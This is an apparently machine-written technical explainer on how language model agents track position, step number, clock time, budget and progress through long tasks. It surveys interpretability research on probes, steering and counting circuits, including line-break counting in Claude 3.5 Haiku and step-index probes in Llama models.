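# How language model agents track elapsed time and progress through long tasks

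## What there is to track in a long task

A language model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model and lets the model work through it in many steps, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and calling other software. One attempt can last for hours. The model has no clock or progress bar, so it must judge how far along it is from the text it receives and produces, or from what it computes while reading that text. Yet the model sets the pace of the work and usually decides when to stop.

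Text reaches the model as tokens, integers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model produces one token at a time, and each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a limit of one million tokens for most current Claude models and 200,000 for older ones. The smaller limit is roughly the length of a 150,000-word book.

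What turns a model into an agent is a loop, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model its instructions and the user's request. The model answers either with a final message or with a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it asks for a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole thing back. This goes on until the model replies without asking for a tool. One model output together with the tool result that answers it is a turn, and one attempt at a task, from first prompt to last message, is an agent run. (OpenAI and Anthropic also use "turn" for everything the model does in response to a single user message, which can take in hundreds of tool calls.)

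An agent run normally ends because the model stopped calling tools, whether or not the work was finished. The text keeps growing until it nears the limit of the context window. Bolin explains that Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a much shorter list of items. After that, an agent a hundred turns into its work may have only a few thousand tokens in its context.

### Looking inside the model

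Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. For every token, a transformer carries a vector, often several thousand numbers long, up through the stack. This vector is the residual stream, also known as the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. With normalisation left out, the rule for layer ℓ is

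h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where attention brings in information from earlier tokens and the MLP, a small network of its own, transforms the vector at each token separately. Because layers add, the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have written so far.

Older transformers added a code for each token's position in the text to its starting vector. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, point out that modern models typically apply positional information inside attention instead, where it affects how strongly one token draws on another. The residual stream of such a model therefore starts with no positional information, so if a running count appears there some layers later, those layers computed it.

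A linear probe is the usual instrument for finding such a count. Researchers record a set of agent runs, save the residual stream at many tokens, and label each token with the true value of the quantity they care about, say the turn number. Then they fit the simplest possible predictor:

prediction = w · h + b

Here h is the residual stream at one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe's output is the estimate when the target is a number, and a further function turns it into a probability when the target is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Researchers assign labels after the run ends, so a label can be something nobody knew during the run, such as how many turns were left. Once fitted, the probe needs only the current h, so researchers can read its output while an agent is working.

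Steering changes the residual stream, rather than reading it as a probe does, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the model runs, researchers replace h with h + αv, where v is a chosen vector and α sets the strength, and look at how the output changes. The vector v can be the probe's weights w, but perhaps more often it is a difference of averages, such as the mean residual stream over late turns minus the mean over early ones.

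### Six quantities, one run

"Knowing where you are" in a task can mean at least six things, and putting numbers on them shows how they differ. In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to find a bug, write a fix, write a new test for it, and get the project's full test suite to pass, all within 200,000 tokens. The agent will need 40 turns. In the first 10, it reads long source files, using about 6,000 tokens and two minutes per turn, and finishes the first three subtasks. It spends the other 30 on the test suite, which produces short output but takes over five minutes each time.

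| | After turn 10 | Whole run, or limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns taken | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Tokens used | 60,000 | 120,000 | 50% |
| Minutes passed | 20 | 180 | 11% |
| Token budget spent | 60,000 | 200,000 (limit) | 30% |
| Subtasks finished | 3 | 4 | 75% |

Position is the number of tokens or characters since a fixed starting point. The step index is the number of the current turn or reasoning step. Clock time is the real time that has passed. The budget is what the agent may still use, in tokens, money, turns or time. For example, an agent might be 60,000 tokens from the start of its run and on step 10, with 20 minutes passed and 140,000 tokens left.

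Relative progress is the share of the run already completed, from 0 to 1, and its value depends on the unit used to measure it. Here it is 0.25 in turns, 0.5 in tokens and 0.11 in minutes, and all three are correct. The budget figure of 30% differs because its denominator is a limit somebody set, which does not depend on how long the work takes.

The completion judgement is the model's estimate of whether the task is finished or nothing more is worth doing. It should be based on how many subtasks are complete. After turn 10, three of the four are complete, so the right judgement is "not yet".

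An agent that confuses these measures can misjudge how much remains. If it goes by subtasks, it is three quarters done after 20 minutes and should expect to need about seven more minutes, but it needs 160. If it somehow knew that it had used half the tokens the run would take and assumed an even pace, it would expect ten more turns, when thirty remain. If it mistook that half for half its token budget, it would start economising unnecessarily, because this run ends with 80,000 tokens unspent.

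### What the model is given and what it must infer

The only information every model gets is the order of the tokens in its context window, which is less informative than its position in the run. After compaction, the token count restarts from a low number while the step index continues. Some interfaces also drop material without summarizing it. For example, Anthropic notes that on older Claude models, the interface removes the model's reasoning from earlier exchanges. The context window may therefore hold far fewer tokens than the agent has produced.

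The model can work out the step index by counting the earlier turns, as long as they are still in the text. It has to count them unless the harness numbers them.

Clock time is hard to track because the order of tokens doesn't show how much time passed between them. A command that ran for five minutes and one that ran for five milliseconds look the same to the model if their output is the same, so it needs a timestamp in a message, a duration printed in a test log, or a tool that returns the time. Harnesses do not always provide these. In the version Bolin describes, Codex starts a run with a message that gives the working directory and the type of command shell but not the time of day. The definition of its tool for running commands includes a timeout in milliseconds, so the model may have to estimate how long a command will take without having been told how long the last one took.

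A model can see its budget only if someone includes it in the model's context. Anthropic puts the total size of the context window into the prompt for four of its models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and adds an update after every tool call with the number of tokens used and remaining. Several newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, get no such updates. Developers can instead set a limit for the whole job, and Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown that the model then sees as it works. Each token counts once toward the limit, however often the harness resends the conversation. The 60,000 in the invented run is counted the same way.

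No harness can fully supply relative progress or the completion judgement. The final length of a run is not determined until it ends. A written plan helps, and Codex has a tool that lets the model update one, but completing three of four items does not show how large the fourth is. The model has to estimate the remaining work from the task, what it has seen so far, and what it learned in training about how long such jobs take.

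### Three standards of evidence

One can ask for proof at three levels when a model behaves as if it is tracking its place in a task, or when a researcher reports finding its internal clock.

The lowest is decodability, which means that a probe fitted on some runs predicts the quantity in other runs. The test runs have to be entirely separate from the fitting data because neighbouring tokens in the same run have much in common. A probe tested on tokens from a run used to fit it could score well by using features specific to that run.

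The usual score for numerical quantities is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between prediction and truth. A probe that guesses turns 9, 12 and 13 when the answer is 10 each time has a mean absolute error of 2 turns. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether the task is finished, the usual score is the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Both scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. For example, if relative progress runs from 0 to 1 and test points are spread evenly from start to finish, a predictor that always answers "halfway" is off by only 0.25 on average.

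A probe has thousands of weights to adjust, so it may also fit patterns that are not there. As one check, Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, which means shuffling or randomising the labels, fitting the same kind of probe again, and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the first result came mostly from the probe's own flexibility.

That check doesn't address a problem particular to this subject, which is that almost every quantity here changes with the length of the text. As the token count rises, so do the number of turns and the elapsed time, while the remaining budget falls. A probe for any of these could be detecting only token position. The problem is worse when runs have similar lengths. If every run in a dataset ended at exactly 120,000 tokens, position divided by 120,000 would equal relative progress, and a probe could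 predict progress perfectly without any information about the work itself.

A stricter standard therefore requires the probe to decode the quantity better than token count alone allows. Researchers fit a baseline predictor that gets only the number of tokens so far and measure how much the probe improves on it. Or they hold the token count fixed and vary other factors, for example by comparing an agent that reaches 60,000 tokens on its tenth turn with one that gets there on its sixtieth. The baseline must use only information available at that moment, because including the final length would give away the answer. The comparison is uninformative for position itself, unless position is measured in a unit other than tokens, such as characters on a line.

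Even a probe that passes this test may have found something the model never uses. Researchers fit the probe after the model has been trained, and the fitting procedure will use any combination of numbers in h that predicts the label. The model's later layers may not read the same combination. Since layers add to the residual stream, a by-product of an early computation can remain there without affecting the output, and Barez and colleagues give such leftovers as one explanation for successful probes. Another explanation is that the probe has picked up something that merely correlates with progress, such as a shift from the vocabulary of error messages to that of summaries. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) remarks that early researchers largely assumed the model used what the probe found.

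The highest standard is therefore intervention. Change the quantity inside the model and its behaviour should change in the way one predicted beforehand. If a direction in the residual stream really does serve as the model's sense of progress, pushing along it ought to make an agent wrap up early, pushing against it ought to keep the agent working, and a random vector of the same length ought to do neither. Removal is the other option. Researchers subtract from h the part that lies along the probe's direction,

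h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

and see what the model can no longer do. One can also edit the text, for instance by moving a timestamp forward an hour. That is a fair test of whether the model uses the timestamp, but by itself it leaves open where in the network the hour goes.

These results are ambiguous too. A steering vector may shift several things at once, so an agent might stop early because steering damaged its reasoning rather than because it believed it was done. A removal that changes nothing is also weak evidence, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues treat steering as evidence that a representation influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of how.

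The evidence needed for a progress signal depends on what the signal is for. A supervisor who wants a progress bar for a running agent can use a signal that the agent itself doesn't use, as long as it tracks progress better than a token count. Explaining why an agent stopped with a quarter of the task undone requires a signal that the agent does use, because otherwise the signal couldn't have contributed to the stop.

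## Position: how a model counts its way through a text

Researchers have come closer to tracing a whole computation, from input tokens to behaviour, for position than for any other quantity. The behaviour is simply ending a line of text in the right place. The residual stream of a modern model starts without information about token order, so following the computation requires knowing how a transformer gets that information.

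### How order gets in

Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream, and for that token and all earlier ones it computes key vectors. The dot product of query i with key j is a score, s(i,j). A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(i,j) = exp s(i,j) / [exp s(i,1) + … + exp s(i,i)]

The head then adds to token i a weighted average of information from the tokens it can attend to. Nothing in the calculation so far depends on those tokens' positions, so swapping two of the earlier ones doesn't change the average.

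Most open models repair this with rotary position encoding, which turns each query and key through angles proportional to the token's position before the head takes the dot product. In two dimensions, take a query that points at angle a and stands at position m, and a key that points at angle b and stands at position n. Their score is proportional to

cos(a − b + (m − n)θ)

where θ is the turn per token. Only the distance m − n matters. A head can learn to look three tokens back, but rotation alone gives it no means of telling token 50 from token 5,000.

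The causal mask partly makes up for this. The mask is the rule that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, which is why the sum in the softmax formula stops at i. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token in the text gets a weight of 1/10 as seen from token 10 and 1/11 as seen from token 11. If the first token is recognisable, the strength of its contribution therefore indicates the current token's position. This works poorly at later positions, because 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 differ by only about a millionth.

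Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, tested how well models work with the mask but no positional encoding. Their largest such model, with 1.3 billion parameters, predicted text almost as well as an otherwise identical model with learned position vectors (perplexity 13.10 against 13.05, where lower is better). They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict each token's position from the residual stream, out of 1,024 possible positions. At the first layer the probe did no better than chance, but a position signal appeared within four layers, and by the middle of the model the predictions were about as accurate as those for the model with position vectors. They were accurate near the start of the text and less precise further in. Shuffling the earlier tokens raised the average loss on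 the next one from about 4 to about 11, so the model does depend on order, though this doesn't prove that it uses the position signal the probe reads. A model trained with neither encoding nor mask failed to learn.

Models with rotary encoding pick up absolute position too. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) predicted attention scores from the distance between tokens, then measured how much adding the tokens' absolute positions improved the prediction. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, absolute position explained a further 30% of the variance for the first five tokens of a text and 0.3% for tokens 200 to 255. They attribute the effect partly to the mask and partly to position signals that earlier layers had added to the residual stream. No single direction carried the effect. In a smaller Llama model,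 removing the direction that best predicted position reduced it by 3%, less than disabling a random set of heads. They did not connect the signal to the model's behavior.

A model's architecture therefore gives it good information about distances, but information about absolute position that fades within a few dozen tokens. The model has to build any count in another unit or from another starting point.

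### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, counts the characters in a line. A lot of text has a fixed line width, including source code, old emails and court rulings. To predict such text well, a model must predict when the next word will not fit. It receives only tokens, with no visible margin and no labels giving their lengths in characters. The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku was predicting the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

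In the example that Gurnee and colleagues trace through the network, lines are limited to 50 characters. The model has to infer this limit from earlier lines, including one of 49 characters and one of 47. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters, so eight remain. The obvious next word is "aluminum", but it needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should output a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

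The computation starts with the learned length of each token, which is present in the token's starting vector. Five heads in the first layer do much of the counting. Each attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One, for instance, attends to the newline for about four tokens and then to the previous four to eight. The attention remaining on the newline therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains. The head converts that to characters at about four per token, and corrects the figure if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Because the heads shift their attention away from the newline at different points, their sum covers more of the line than any one head could. The result is close to a sum of token lengths, though the method is more like combining overlapping estimates.

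Those five heads estimate the count well, with an R² of 0.93, meaning that their predictions account for 93% of the variation in the true count. Eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97, and a linear probe on the whole residual stream after the second layer reaches 0.985. Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve, since multiplying the number of tokens since the last newline by four would already give a fair guess.

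The model stores the count along a curve, rather than the straight line that the probe's accuracy might suggest. For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all tokens with that count. The resulting points form a twisting curve, something like a helix, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among them. The researchers call the curve a manifold, meaning here that a single number is enough to specify a position on it, even though it winds through several dimensions.

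The researchers first found the curve through features, which are directions that a separate training procedure picks out because only a few are active at any one token. Of the ten million features in their dictionary, ten respond to the character count, each over its own range. Two were active on the word "called", one that fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another that fires between about 45 and 65. The ten ranges overlap and together cover the whole curve, much as place cells in a mouse's brain each fire in one part of a track and together cover all of it. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the exact count after the second layer. Its root mean square error was 5 characters, and later layers make the estimate more precise.

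The reason for the curve becomes clear once the model has to compare the count with the line width. Newline tokens carry a count of their own, the width of the line they ended. Certain attention heads, known as boundary heads, form their query from the current character count and their key from that width. If both numbers lay on straight lines, a head could do little more than multiply them. But 42 × 50 and 30 × 70 are both 2,100, and in one case eight characters remain and in the other forty. On a curve, the head can rotate one set of points against the other. A two-dimensional sketch shows the effect. Put count i at angle iθ on a circle and width w at angle wθ, and let the head add a fixed turn of εθ to the count. The score is then

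cos((w − i − ε)θ)

which peaks when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. This is the principle of rotary encoding over again, except that here the model learned the rotation in training and applies it to characters. In Haiku the points lie on the more complicated curve, but the heads do the same thing with it.

A single boundary head gives ambiguous readings: one head responds about equally to 5 and to 17 remaining characters. The model uses several heads in the same layer, commonly about three, with different values of ε, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes such cases. In the example, this sum places the word "called" about eight characters from the edge. How the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit is still unknown.

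In the last step, near the end of the network, the model represents the characters remaining on the line and the length of the likely next token in almost perpendicular sets of directions. Adding the two vectors lets a flat boundary separate cases where the token fits from cases where it doesn't. For example, when the next word needs ten characters and only eight remain, the sum falls on the newline side of the boundary, and Haiku gives a newline a probability of 0.79. On real text, a three-dimensional version of this boundary predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, and some of its errors occur because the model guessed the next word wrongly.

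### Changing the count

All of this could describe a by-product that the model never uses, so Gurnee and colleagues intervened. Deleting the count's dimensions from one early layer made Haiku much worse at predicting newlines and had little effect on its other predictions. They also replaced the count. At the end of the aluminum line, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for some other count c:

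h − μ(42) + μ(c)

Making this substitution in the six dimensions alone, on the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same substitution also worked on the representation of characters remaining. These results meet the standard of intervention, which cannot be met with a probe score.

The researchers also disrupted the mechanism by changing only the text. The heads that attend to the last newline sometimes attend instead to the string @@, which marks a place where the line count should restart in the output of the version-control program git. Inserting @@ into the aluminum prompt, with the line length unchanged, drew the heads away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. The researchers call this a visual illusion. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction.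 The few that did serious damage, such as >> and }}, mostly looked like code or delimiters. This may matter for coding agents, because their context windows are full of such strings, which can make the count start from the wrong place.

### The same counter in open models

Others have looked for this counter in open-weight models. The widest search is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026). Sinii and Balagansky wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the newline, and fitted linear probes at every layer.

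| Model | Newlines predicted | Best probe R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.363 | 6 |

The curve appears in the stronger models, and three dimensions capture nearly all of it. It tends to appear later in the network than it does in Haiku. Model size matters less than one would expect. The largest GPT-2 has several times as many parameters as Pythia-410m but predicts less than a third as many newlines, which Sinii and Balagansky attribute to differences in training data. Probes do about equally well on the two Pythia models, yet the larger model gets nearly twice as many line breaks right, so its advantage doesn't come from a more readable count.

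These probes are weaker evidence than the Haiku experiments because they involved no intervention on the count. Every document also had the same width, so the characters used and the characters left always added up to about 150, and the probe cannot distinguish the two.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) went further, testing Llama-3.1-8B on line widths up to 300 characters. The model's line breaks missed by 13.5 characters on average. The researchers then trained a small add-on to move the average vector for each count towards its place on an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. This reduced the error to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training on line breaks. That is good evidence that the helix is involved in placing line breaks. But copying the adjusted coordinates back into the original model did not reproduce the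 improvement, so the training must also have changed something outside the helix.

### Why large counts crowd together

Each of Haiku's ten features responds to a range of counts along the line, and these ranges widen as the counts grow, so the model distinguishes 10 from 15 more sharply than 110 from 115. People and animals judge numbers in a similar way.

One cause may be the softmax. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, analysed the simplest case, one attention head that has to count the spaces in a text. Because softmax weights add up to 1, the head outputs an average and cannot output a sum. If the text contains n spaces and nothing else except an end marker, and the marker weighs as much as γ spaces, the spaces' share of the average is

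n / (n + γ)

This share approaches 1 without reaching it, and each additional space raises it by less. With γ = 100, going from 0 spaces to 1 raises it by about 0.0099, from 100 to 101 by 0.0025, and from 1,000 to 1,001 by 0.00008. A later stage that uses the count has to magnify these differences, which also magnifies any noise.

A larger γ makes the steps more even but also smaller. To count correctly up to L after rounding, γ must grow as L², and the size of the model's weight vectors must grow in proportion to L. Layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard length, turns the count into an angle. The angular steps also shrink, but with a learned rescaling afterwards the weights need to grow only as L^(3/4). Attention without softmax or normalisation gives equal steps and avoids this problem. An output stage with a separate vector for every possible count also avoids the growing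 weights, but the model must store all those vectors. The proofs cover a single head in a single layer. They show what weights could do, which may differ from what training produces. Haiku has many heads sharing the work, which may avoid part of the difficulty.

This implies that absolute errors should grow over long spans. Haiku's error of 5 characters is about 7% of 75, the middle of its range. If a model could keep the same proportion over the 60,000 tokens that the invented coding agent had used by turn 10, it would be off by around 4,000 tokens. That extrapolates the result more than a thousandfold, so the figure itself means little, but it is plausible that a model could tell early from late in a task and still be unable to tell one turn from the next.

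### Counting in long contexts

Crowding is only one reason models miscount. They also give wrong answers when a probe can read the right one from their activations. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked Qwen3-8B how many animals of one kind a passage mentions. Probes recovered the count with an R² above 0.99, yet the model answered correctly only 7.2% of the time under the main protocol, and 38.8% at best with other prompt formats. A model chooses each token by comparing its final residual stream with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The directions that encode the count were no better aligned with the digits' vectors than random directions. After Garcia retrained those vectors, accuracy rose to 60.7% when the output was restricted to digits, but was 0% when the model could write freely. A small change to the attention layers raised accuracy on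 free answers to 83.1%, so much of the problem arises before the output step.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) had models count ten repetitions of the word "apple". Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 every time, and Venkatesh traced the 8 to the MLP of one late layer. A probe still read the correct count with an R² above 0.99, but it may have read position instead, because the count rises in step with the length of the prompt in a list of identical one-token words. Counting errors probably don't have a single cause, since *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that different model families give different wrong numbers for identical prompts. For agents, a wrong answer to "how many steps have you taken?" doesn't show that the residual stream lacks the number.

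Models count much more accurately when they reason in writing first. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered up to 20 short records through long passages and asked models from twelve groups to count them. When the models answered directly, their median accuracy in a 1,000-token passage was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning in writing first raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

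The difference shows up inside the models. When Qwen3-8B answers directly, its attention heads attend to all the records at once from the final token. A linear probe could estimate each record's running number with an R² of 0.91, but matching each record to the number with the nearest average vector gave the exact number only 46% of the time. The averages for neighbouring numbers also moved closer together as the count rose, the same crowding described earlier. When the model writes the records out one by one, its heads attend mainly to the next record to be listed. The same matching method, applied to the items in the written list, was right 98% of the time.

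Shan and colleagues then tried to alter the running count in unnumbered written lists by copying the model's internal state at the end of item k into the end of item k − 1. Qwen3-8B skipped a record and continued from there in 24 of 30 trials, compared with none of 30 when they copied in the item's own state. The copied state also contains the content of record k, so the model may have been following the record as much as the count. Once the list was complete, the model relied on it rather than on the original records. Accuracy was 97% with the records blanked out and 1% with the list blanked out.

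If each lookup fails 1% of the time, a model lists 20 items correctly in about 82% of cases, and longer contexts make each lookup less reliable. With five records in 20,000 tokens, written reasoning raised the accuracy of one of the small Gemma models only from 33.3% to 43.3%. An agent's list is also useful only if it survives compaction.

### From a line of text to an agent run

The line-breaking circuit shows that a transformer can keep a running count in a unit that appears nowhere in its input, infer a limit from context, work out how much remains and act on it. An agent needs roughly these abilities to stay within a budget. But Haiku's count restarts at every newline, and Gurnee and colleagues measured it only up to 150 characters, or roughly 40 tokens. An agent run can be more than a thousand times as long. A large context window does not solve this problem because, as the review *Position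 Encoding in Transformers* (2026) points out, being able to compute position codes for a given length does not mean a model can use that much context effectively.

Line breaking is also unusually easy to learn, because fixed-width text is common in training data and every line tests the model's count within a few dozen tokens. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer only on line breaks and found that the curve appeared fairly abruptly, together with accurate predictions. Deleting the dimensions that hold the count had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve formed. The model learned to count when its training required it, but ordinary text seldom requires a model to track that it is 60,000 tokens into a job. Training on long agent tasks might require this, but results about line breaks can't show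 whether it does.

Models don't represent every count as a neat curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for such curves in two Gemma models and one Qwen model, testing bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found curves when the model could compute the value locally from the tokens' identity. When it had to combine information from different places in the text, or extract it from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Counting the turns of an agent run seems closer to the second case, because long and irregular tool results separate the turns.

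## Step and turn number

Steps and turns vary in length, so a model can't count them exactly by adding up token lengths, as it can with characters. One turn may return a single line of output and the next a whole source file. To know that it is on its seventh turn, a model has to recognise where each turn ends and add one. It could also guess the turn number from its position in the text, so evidence for an ordinal count, which doesn't depend on length, has to rule out that kind of guess.

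### A region for each step

The most detailed evidence comes from models writing out solutions to school maths problems. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The base version was trained only to continue text, the instruct version was trained further to follow instructions, and the distilled version learned to reason at length from another model's written reasoning. They prompted each model to begin every step with a label ("Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on) and to put a fixed marker before its final answer.

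The researchers saved the residual stream at the token just before each step label, when the model is between steps, and at the token just before the answer marker. At every layer, they fitted a separate yes-or-no linear probe for each step number. For example, they fitted the probe for step 3 to distinguish states just before "Step 3:" from all the others.

For step 1, the probes were over 99% accurate at every layer of all three models, and for step 2 they reached that level by layer 2. For later steps, they became accurate only at deeper layers. The step 5 probe's accuracy started between 58% and 77% at the bottom of the network and passed 90% only after layer 6 of 32. Accuracy for steps 3 to 5 eventually came close to 100% in the base and instruct models, but stayed somewhat lower in the distilled model, though above 90%.

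Probes fitted on one version also worked on the others, with accuracy above 90% at the best layer for nearly every pair. The median chain length is four steps for the instruct model, five for the distilled model and six for the base model. The transfer favours a count from the start over a measure of relative progress, because only a count would put step 3 of four and step 3 of six in the same region. The same probes reached at least 85% accuracy on harder maths problems and on multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

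### What the probes may be reading

Some of these results are weak evidence that the model tracks the step number. The token before "Step 1:" is the end of the prompt, which is the same for every problem, so a probe can recognise it without any count. That would explain the 99% at the lowest layer, where the vector reflects little more than the token itself.

From step 2 onwards, a more serious problem is that the text contains the step numbers. Just before writing "Step 4:", the model can attend to "Step 3:". If attention retrieves that label and later layers compute the next number, a probe can read the 4 even though the model has not counted the steps.

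Sun and colleagues tested this by asking the instruct model to think step by step without prescribing a format. It still wrote "Step" labels in 64.5% of its answers. The rest were paragraphs, separate lines, numbered lists or a single block of text. For these, the researchers took states at natural breaks, such as the ends of paragraphs. They applied the old probes without refitting them. Over all the free-form answers, best-layer accuracy was 93% for step 1, 83% to 84% for steps 2 to 4 and 88% for step 5. In the answers without "Step" labels, it was at least 84% for every step. Numbered lists still contain a number to copy, but they make up only about a sixth of the unlabeled answers, so copying a label can't be the whole explanation.

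An accuracy of 84% may not show that the probes detect the step number. The free-form answers average about five segments, and each also has a state before the answer, so any given step number accounts for roughly one state in six. If the test data kept those proportions, a probe that always answered "no" would be right about 84% of the time. A result from one of the free-form formats also suggests this problem. The step 3 probe was most accurate there, at 86%, at the very bottom of the network, where a count is unlikely to exist.

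The control with shuffled labels is inconclusive. Probes fitted to random step numbers scored 59%, which seems well below the free-form probes' score, but the researchers weighted the two classes equally during fitting. This discourages a probe from always answering "no" and probably explains why the control didn't score above 80%. The free-form probes may well contain real information about the step, but determining how much would require knowing how often they correctly identified step 3 and how often they mistook other steps for it.

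Shuffling does not rule out token position either, and Sun and colleagues report no baseline that predicts the step from the number of tokens so far. Other studies of reasoning chains do include position controls. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) tried to identify what kind of operation a model was performing, such as extracting facts from the question or stating the final answer, from relative token position alone. Position was informative, especially for those two operations, but probes on the hidden states did better for every operation in all three models tested. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for position more directly than shuffling does, by giving all states at one place in the chain the same random label, so that a probe can succeed only by recognising the place. Neither method has yet separated step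 number from token count.

Separate yes-or-no probes can show that the states before steps 2, 3 and 4 differ, but not that they are arranged in order, with 3 between 2 and 4, as they would be in a count. The evidence also goes only as far as step 5, while an agent may take hundreds of turns.

### The state before an answer

The states just before the answer marker occupy a separate region. At the lowest layer, a probe identified them with over 99% accuracy in the distilled model, compared with 93% in the base model and 80% in the instruct model. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes the model converge on this region earlier in the network. However, the probe's accuracy at the lowest layer may only mean that the distilled model tends to write a particular token before it answers.

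The evidence for this region is stronger than for the step numbers because the researchers steered with it. Their vector is the average difference between the state before the answer and the states before each step k:

s = average over k of [h(before answer) − h(before step k)]

They added the direction s, scaled by α, to the residual stream in five layers while the model was writing. Positive values of α shortened the reasoning and negative values lengthened it, fairly steadily, up to a strength of about 0.8. At strengths up to 0.4, accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. Beyond 0.8, the model looped and repeated its steps, so longer output no longer meant more work. The direction is therefore plausibly part of the mechanism that ends the model's reasoning. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses a step number, because nobody moved a state from the step 2 region to the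 step 4 region and checked which step label the model wrote next.

The model's state near the end of the chain also helps predict whether the answer will be right. A classifier using the state before the answer marker and the change since the last step reached an AUC of up to 0.87, compared with 0.63 for the change from step 1 to step 2 and 0.65 for the number of steps alone. The late signal hardly weakened when the researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions by length. However, the classifier transferred poorly, with its AUC falling to 0.73 on the harder maths problems and 0.60 on free-form answers to the original ones. The signal is also available only after the reasoning is over, so it can serve as a last check but gives little early warning.

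The classifier helped somewhat as a final check. Inserting "Wait, let me double check" before every answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 points, mostly by disrupting solutions that were already right. Inserting it only in the 12% of cases that the classifier flagged lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Another method worked better on long problems. The researchers computed the average state of correct solutions at each step and moved the model's state back towards that average whenever the two differed too much. Accuracy on six-step problems rose from 75.4% to 83.0%, with a similar gain at seven steps and almost none at five or fewer.

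### An index that does not follow length

Better evidence for an ordinal index comes from a different task, in which models answer questions about a list of facts. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and recorded how the residual stream at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Averaged over many lists, this change gives a vector that roughly represents moving from the first fact to the second. Zhou then added such vectors to questions about lists with new names and foods. With four facts in each list, this switched the model to the intended fact in 84.1% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% for a Gemma model and 36.2% for a Llama model. Random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect.

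Two variations show that the index follows the order of facts more closely than the order of names or token distance. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In lists of this kind, a vector chosen by the order of facts worked in 65.3% of Qwen cases, and one chosen by the order of names never did. Zhou also put filler between the facts so that order and token distance implied different answers. Qwen's answers matched order 72 percentage points more often than distance, and the other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. Unlike the step probes, this test separates order from token distance, and it does so with an intervention.

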